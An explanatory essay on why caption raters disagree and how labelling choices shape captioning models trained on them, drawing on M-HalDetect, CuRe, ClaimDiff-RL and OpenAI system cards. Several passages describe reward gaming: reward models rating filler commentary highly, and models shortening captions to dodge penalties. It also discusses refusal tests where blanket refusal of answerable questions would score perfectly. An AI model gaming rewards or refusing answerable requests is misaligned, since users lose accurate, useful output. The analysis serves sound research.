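If one of three raters rejects the caption "she is waiting for a bus", the form doesn't show why, although the remedy depends on the reason.

| Cause | Why the rater rejects the claim | Training | Majority vote | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Overlooked the sign | Helps a little | Works if slips are independent | No help |
| Different threshold | Wants to be 90 per cent sure | Works, with examples near the line | Gives an answer but hides the dispute | Work well |
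| Different background knowledge | Doesn't know that the sign marks a bus stop | Helps if the facts are easy to teach | Fails if most raters lack the knowledge | Show a spread but not its cause |
| Different reading | Takes it to mean that she will board the next bus | Works if someone foresees the ambiguity | Picks the more popular reading | Misleading if averaged |

Majority votes are best at removing careless mistakes. If each rater makes a slip on 12 per cent of claims, and the slips are independent, a majority vote of three raters will be wrong about 4 per cent of the time and a vote of five about 1.4 per cent. The slips may not be independent when something is hard to see. Do and colleagues show a photograph with an American flag so faint that most raters could miss it, and might then call a true claim about the flag false.

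Researchers can also screen out careless workers. In each batch of ten examples, Do and colleagues hid one that all three of them had agreed on, and workers couldn't submit the batch unless they got it right. Because the hidden examples were clear cases, this caught people who weren't paying attention without penalising those who were strict.

Better attention did not remove all disagreement, though. After the workers had finished, Do and colleagues checked 150 of the new labels and disagreed with 18. They attributed 6 of these disagreements to mistakes by the workers and 12 to ambiguity in the examples.

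When raters' thresholds differ, a majority vote sets a line that nobody chose. The five raters in the model would accept any claim with support above 0.6, the middle threshold, but a different rater on the panel might move that line. With smaller panels, the line can also change from one claim to the next. If each claim went to three of the five raters at random, a claim with support of 0.7 would pass in seven of the ten possible panels and fail in the other three, so similar claims would get different labels depending only on which raters judged them.

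Graded labels avoid this by having raters record how much support they see. All five would record 0.7, and users of the data could choose a cut-off that suits their purpose. Real raters wouldn't agree so closely, but their differences in strictness would no longer decide between a yes and a no. Training could instead give everyone the same threshold. SHEEP's raters still split on 44 per cent of the random sample after being trained and briefed, although their guideline didn't specify how sure they had to be.

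A rater who seems lenient may be applying a different criterion. In *COBIAS* (2024), annotators judged whether a model had suggested relevant context for a statement. Their agreement was slightly below chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.08, and one annotator said yes 95.8 per cent of the time. Interviews showed that the annotators disagreed about what counted as context. The one who nearly always said yes cared only whether the wording was correct, while two others wanted concrete information. Graded labels would have quantified their disagreement but not revealed the misunderstanding behind it.

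Background knowledge is the hardest of the four to even out. In a majority vote, the English-language writers who took the Dutch street organ for a truck or trailer would have outvoted anyone who recognised it. Averaging is no better, because if one rater gives the right answer a 95 per cent chance and two others give it 20 per cent, the mean is 45 per cent. It would make more sense to let raters say they don't know, and to send those pictures to someone who might know.

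Raters sometimes don't think to use what they know. In sentences with *complement coercion*, such as "she began the book", the listener has to supply the missing activity, which is usually reading but could be writing. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes disagreement about such sentences to people's difficulty in imagining a different scenario, and suggests training them to find more interpretations. Similarly, a rater may know that people get lifts from friends but not think of it, and so treat the bus as certain. A caption guideline could ask raters to name one other reason the woman might be standing there before they score the claim.

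If raters read a claim in different ways, their average can describe an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose half of them take "she is waiting for a bus" to mean that she intends to catch some bus, and give it 0.8, while the other half take it to mean that she will board the next one, and give it 0.3. The mean, 0.55, is wrong for both readings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend keeping the whole distribution of judgments instead of a mean or a majority label. The distribution would show two groups here, but researchers would need to ask for reasons to learn what divides them. Do and colleagues had workers highlight the words that had decided their answers and write a short explanation. Researchers could use explanations like these to rewrite the claim as "she intends to catch a bus" and ask again.

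Raters can also agree to accept a claim they should reject, and none of these methods will detect that. In one pair of sentences from *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, the first gives the share of a company's hospital beds that are empty, and the second repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The first sentence doesn't mention a report, yet 97 of 100 people accepted the second as true. Only 7 accepted a claim that windsurfing equipment was available "all year round", perhaps because that addition mattered more to the sentence's meaning.

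Raters could accept the caption "a commuter is standing at a bus stop" in the same way. They would see someone standing at a bus stop and pass the whole sentence, including its guess about where she is going. Splitting the caption into separate claims first, as MHaluBench does, would require each rater to accept or reject "she is a commuter" on its own.

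## What the line does to models trained on the labels

A developer who trains a model on raters' labels has to turn each decision, such as the one about "she is a commuter", into a number. That number can change the model's captions in ways that no rater intended. In an early experiment, from 2023, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared two ways of treating interpretation in training and got very different results. They used their own dataset of labelled descriptions, M-HalDetect, and a captioning model, InstructBLIP, that is now obsolete.

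### When commentary counts as accurate

Raters chose from four labels. "Accurate" covered objects, descriptions and any relationships that raters could accurately infer from the image. Raters marked an ungrounded interpretation "Analysis" if it was plausible and "Inaccurate" if it was not. They used "Unsure" only as a last resort, and any words they left unmarked counted as "Accurate".

Under these rules, a rater could label "she is waiting for a bus" Accurate or Analysis. A rater who found "she is late" plausible would label it Analysis, the same label as the remark that a picture "captures the hustle and bustle of a busy city street".

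Raters labelled parts of sentences, but the reward model used to choose between descriptions scored whole sentences. Gunjal and colleagues treated a sentence as Inaccurate if any part was labelled Inaccurate or Unsure, so a rater who couldn't decide about a detail had the same effect on training as one who had found a mistake.

They trained one reward model with two classes, merging Analysis into Accurate, and another with three. The two-class model gave low scores to hallucinations, as they wanted, but it also gave very high scores to commentary. They suspected that harmless commentary is much easier to recognise than a correct factual description. The effect could arise like this:

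1. Closing remarks about a lively atmosphere suit almost any street, so raters seldom find them implausible and mark them Analysis.
2. After the merger, nearly all these remarks carry the label Accurate.
3. The reward model can recognise such a remark from its wording and be almost certain that it is safe. To judge "three cars are waiting at the lights", it has to count the cars, so it is less certain.
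4. The score for a description is an average over its sentences, so every added remark improves it.

Each sentence's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that it contains no hallucination. A description's score is the average over its sentences, and lower is better. Suppose a description has four factual sentences, each with a probability of 0.7. Its score is 0.36. If the captioning model adds two sentences of commentary with a probability of 0.98 each, the score improves to 0.24, although the factual sentences are no more accurate. A developer who generated many descriptions and kept the best-scoring one would tend to keep the one with the most commentary.

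The three-class model labelled 71.4 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 79.2 per cent for the two-class model, but its task was harder. When Gunjal and colleagues merged its Accurate and Analysis predictions, it did about as well as the two-class model. They used the three-class model to choose between descriptions because it could also distinguish description from commentary.

To test the result, people labeled new descriptions of 50 other pictures. The truthful share of the descriptive text was 0.71 for the original InstructBLIP and 0.87 when the reward model picked the best of 64 descriptions. For the descriptions it ranked worst of the 64, the share was 0.53. Picking the best of 16 raised the share for another captioning model, mPLUG-OWL, from 0.48 to 0.71.

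### Ignoring commentary or penalising it

Generating 64 descriptions to use one is slow, so Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labels. A common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. They had no pairs, only descriptions with good and bad parts, so they used their own version, fine-grained direct preference optimisation, which makes the good parts more likely and the bad parts less likely.

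Let y be a labelled part of a description, and x everything that comes before it, including the image. The change that training has made to the probability of y is

r = log [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)],

where π_old is the probability under the original model and π_new the probability under the model in training. The penalty for that part is

L = −log σ(βk),

where k is r for a part the developer wants and −r for a part the developer doesn't want. Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the penalty responds to a change. Training reduces the average penalty. At the start r is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of an accurate part, or halves that of an inaccurate one, the penalty for that part falls to 0.53.

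Gunjal and colleagues tried both leaving analysis out of the calculation and treating it as unwanted, like a hallucination. The table gives the share of the descriptive text that was truthful, first when the model always chose the most likely next word and then when it chose more randomly.

| Training | Likeliest word | More random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Not given |
| Analysis ignored | 0.83 | 0.75 |
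| Analysis penalised | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Ignoring commentary reduced the untruthful share by 41 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.17. Penalising commentary eliminated the improvement. Fifty pictures are too few to distinguish 0.70 from 0.71, but the difference between ignoring and penalising commentary is large in both columns.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest a possible cause. InstructBLIP often ended with a sentence of commentary. If training makes that sentence less likely, the model may keep describing the picture after it has no accurate details left to add.

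The extra text would have to be quite bad to explain the whole difference. Suppose that, with either treatment, 83 of the first 100 descriptive words are truthful. To bring the share down to 0.70, the model could add 40 words of which only 15 are truthful, since 98/140 is 0.70. We could test the conjecture by comparing the opening sentences under the two treatments. If the conjecture is right, those sentences should be about equally accurate, and most of the extra errors should be near the end of the captions.

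Neither result shows whether the model's speculation became better supported, because the truthful share leaves out everything labelled Analysis. An implausible interpretation would still lower the share, because raters mark it as Inaccurate. But if training had led the model to replace "she is waiting for a bus" with "she is late for work", and raters had labelled both as Analysis, the share would have stayed the same.

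M-HalDetect's Analysis class is too broad for a developer who wants to reward an inference that the picture supports, penalise a guess that it doesn't, and ignore a remark about the bustle of city life. Raters would need three labels in place of that one.

### Newer rewards and the same guess

In some recent caption training, a model replaces the rater and a prompt replaces the guideline. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called CuRe. A model splits a caption into claims and sorts them into ten categories, including one for actions and another for emotion and atmosphere. The same model then checks each claim against the video and marks it as supported, conflicting or uncertain. The prompt for this step tells the model not to use "logical reasoning or common-sense inference", and to choose "uncertain"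 when in doubt. Uncertain and conflicting claims both earn no reward.

Part of the reward is a precision score for each category,

p = (m + 0.5u) / n,

where n is the number of claims in the category, m the number of supported claims that also appear in a reference caption, and u the number of supported claims that don't. Suppose a caption of a video of our bus stop has three claims about actions. "She is standing" appears in the reference, "she is looking up the road" doesn't, and the verifier accepts both. The third is "she is waiting for a bus".

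If the verifier marks the third claim uncertain, the score is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Without that claim, it would be 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the verifier accepts the claim and the reference also contains it, the score is 2.5/3, or 0.83. The captioning model could therefore learn to mention waiting or to avoid it, depending on whether the verifier treats waiting as a claim that requires common sense.

CuRe made captions more accurate. On a benchmark that checks captions for events, its precision was 48 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained only to imitate example captions, though the share of reference events covered fell from 39 to 36 per cent. For one SpongeBob cartoon, a model without CuRe training described the impact lines drawn around a sack as spraying water and wrote that SpongeBob was getting drenched. The CuRe model described the lines and the character's reaction. But it still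 interpreted what it saw in another cartoon, writing that a disguised trap was "turning the exchange into a directed trap setup", which is a claim about what somebody intends.

*ClaimDiff-RL* treats interpretation more leniently. Its judge, also a model, lists the differences between a caption and a reference caption, checks each against the image, and grades the caption's errors. A false claim is a major error, leaving out a secondary detail is a medium one, and a subjective interpretation that contradicts no facts is a minor one. The default weights are 1.6, 1.25 and 1. One version of the reward is

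R = 1 − E / (1.6 × D),

where D is the number of differences and E the total weight of the caption's errors. With five differences and one error, a caption that invents a bus gets 0.80, one that leaves out the woman's bag gets 0.84, and one that adds a harmless interpretation gets 0.88. Leaving something out therefore costs more than interpreting a little too freely. The effect on "she is late" depends on whether the judge calls it a subjective interpretation or a fabrication.

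The two methods also differ in how they treat claims that the image neither supports nor contradicts. *ClaimDiff-RL* includes a test on 160 pictures that counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. "She is late" would not count as a hallucination on that test, but it would lower a caption's reward in CuRe.

Neither paper compares ignoring interpretation with penalising it, so we can't tell from them whether the 2023 result would hold for a current model. It might not, because the conjecture depends on InstructBLIP's tendency to stop after a closing remark. CuRe also deducts points from captions with more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference, which should make a model less likely to write overlong captions.

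Other recent work helps little with this question because it sorts captions differently. *VCap* (2026) uses a reward model to score correctness, completeness and text quality separately. Saito and colleagues sort the errors in HalDec-Bench into types such as attribute, number and relation. These categories can show that a model has become worse at counting, but not that it has started guessing at people's motives.

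Model judges are also less reliable on good captions. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito and colleagues measured how often a detector scored a correct sentence above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so 85 per cent of the time on sentences by the older ShareGPT and 76 per cent on those by GPT-5, but only 54 per cent on its own. Its captions were hard for every detector, so this isn't necessarily favouritism. The low score still matters for *ClaimDiff-RL*, in which a preview version of the same model wrote the reference captions and judged the results. Three human experts checked about 300 of its judgments there and found 87 per cent correct.

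### Inferences about people

Developers treat some guesses about people as a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem. OpenAI calls them "ungrounded inference" and has used the term in several system cards, the documents in which it reports a model's risks and test results.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify people in pictures, to state their sensitive traits, such as age or race, or to draw conclusions about them from traits that are "not visually present". In one test, someone asked the model to advise a woman in a picture, and it talked about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI called refusal "a conservative approach" and hoped the model might later answer questions about people when the risk was low.

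According to Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*, a blog post by a company that sells tools for testing AI, GPT-4V refused every request for an ungrounded inference. OpenAI also measured the share of refusals that were concise, which rose from 7.5 to 50 per cent. That figure describes style and doesn't show whether the model refused the right requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applies the idea to voices and divides it into two categories. "Ungrounded inference" now covers traits that nobody could infer from the audio alone, such as a speaker's occupation, intelligence or religious beliefs. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that a listener could plausibly work out from the audio, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for the first kind of inference and to hedge its answers to requests for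 the second, for example by saying that someone sounds as if they have a British accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60 per cent in an early version to 84 per cent in the released one.

This is close to a rule based on how well the evidence supports a claim, with hedging for claims in the middle. But the examples in the middle group aren't equally well supported. A listener can hear an accent but has to infer nationality from it, and many people with British accents are not British.

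OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) defines ungrounded inferences as those "not justified by the information the user has provided", whether in the image or in the text. This is close to the definition of an unwarranted inference, though both examples, "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?", are about people. The table shows how often three models, none of them still in production, refused such requests.

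| Model | Ordinary requests | Requests designed to get round the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 81% |
| o1 | 95% | 82% |

A model that refused every question about a person, including questions that the picture answers, would score 100 per cent on this test. OpenAI notes only that such questions "typically" have no answer in the image. If a picture shows a woman in a firefighter's helmet and coat aiming a hose at a burning house, the question "what job does she have?" has a well-supported answer, and a refusal would be unhelpful.

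The scores may also be poor predictors of what a model writes in captions. A model could refuse to answer "what job does she have?" and still write "a nurse stands in a corridor" when asked to describe the same picture. To measure that, testers would have to collect ordinary captions, find the jobs, relationships and motives the model mentioned without being asked about them, and check whether the picture contained a clue to each.

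### What strict and lenient labels cost

If labels penalise mistakes but not omissions, a model can improve its score by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested this by having a judge give each caption a single mark out of ten. The judge was told to consider both coverage and accuracy, but to penalise hallucinations more than omissions. Captions soon contained fewer hallucinations, but they also became much shorter and left out more. When the judge had no reference caption, the captioning model's score for reporting object counts fell from 44 to 31 on a separate benchmark.

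Grading each error by severity gave the researchers more control, but reducing one kind of error still increased another. The weights in the next table are for minor, medium and major errors, in that order.

| Weights | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

From the first row to the last, captions had 0.86 fewer hallucinations and 0.43 more missing facts, or two fewer false claims for each additional omission. That would be a good trade-off for a news agency, but perhaps not for someone who uses captions to search a photo library. Gunjal and colleagues noticed a similar drawback in 2023, when some descriptions became slightly more generic after training.

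The missing facts in the table are things that a person had mentioned in a caption of the same picture, and the figures don't show how many were inferences. When a strict caption leaves out an inference, how much the reader loses depends on whether the caption keeps the evidence. A blind reader learns very little from "A woman stands by a pole." "A woman stands beside a bus stop, looking toward the oncoming traffic" doesn't mention waiting, but most readers will infer it. Captions that keep the evidence are longer, and they fail with readers who don't know what the clue means. The caption writer or model must also know which details are clues, and a model won't learn that the woman's gaze matters more than the colour of her bag from a reward that counts every visible detail equally.

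Van Miltenburg warned that caption writers may all speculate in the same stereotyped way. If lenient raters accept those guesses, a model trained on their labels will learn them. Choosing the highest-scoring caption can then make the guesses far more common.

Suppose that in the imaginary hospital where everyone wears the same scrubs, a captioning model calls a woman "a nurse" in one caption out of ten and "a woman in scrubs" in the other nine. Raters prefer "a nurse" 55 times in 100 because it is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gives "a nurse" a lead of only 0.2 in the reward model's score, but if the captions are otherwise equally good, a caption that says "nurse" will still score highest. When the developer generates 16 captions and keeps the best, it will say "nurse" if at least one of the 16 does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. With 64 captions,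 the probability is 99.9 per cent.

A guess that the model used to make occasionally has become its standard caption for women in scrubs, including all the women doctors, even though nearly half of the raters' choices went against it. Strict labels can also turn a slim majority into a near-constant habit, in this case of leaving a claim out. If 55 choices in 100 favoured the caption without "waiting for a bus", the model would almost never mention waiting, although raters often disagree about such claims and a different panel might have preferred the caption that included it.

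Wrongly guessing that someone is waiting for a bus does less harm than wrongly guessing that someone is a nurse, so the two guesses don't have to meet the same standard. A developer who kept guesses about jobs and errands in separate classes could penalise "nurse" heavily and leave "waiting for a bus" alone. If both are in one class, as they could be in M-HalDetect, a penalty strong enough to remove "nurse" would probably remove "waiting for a bus" too.
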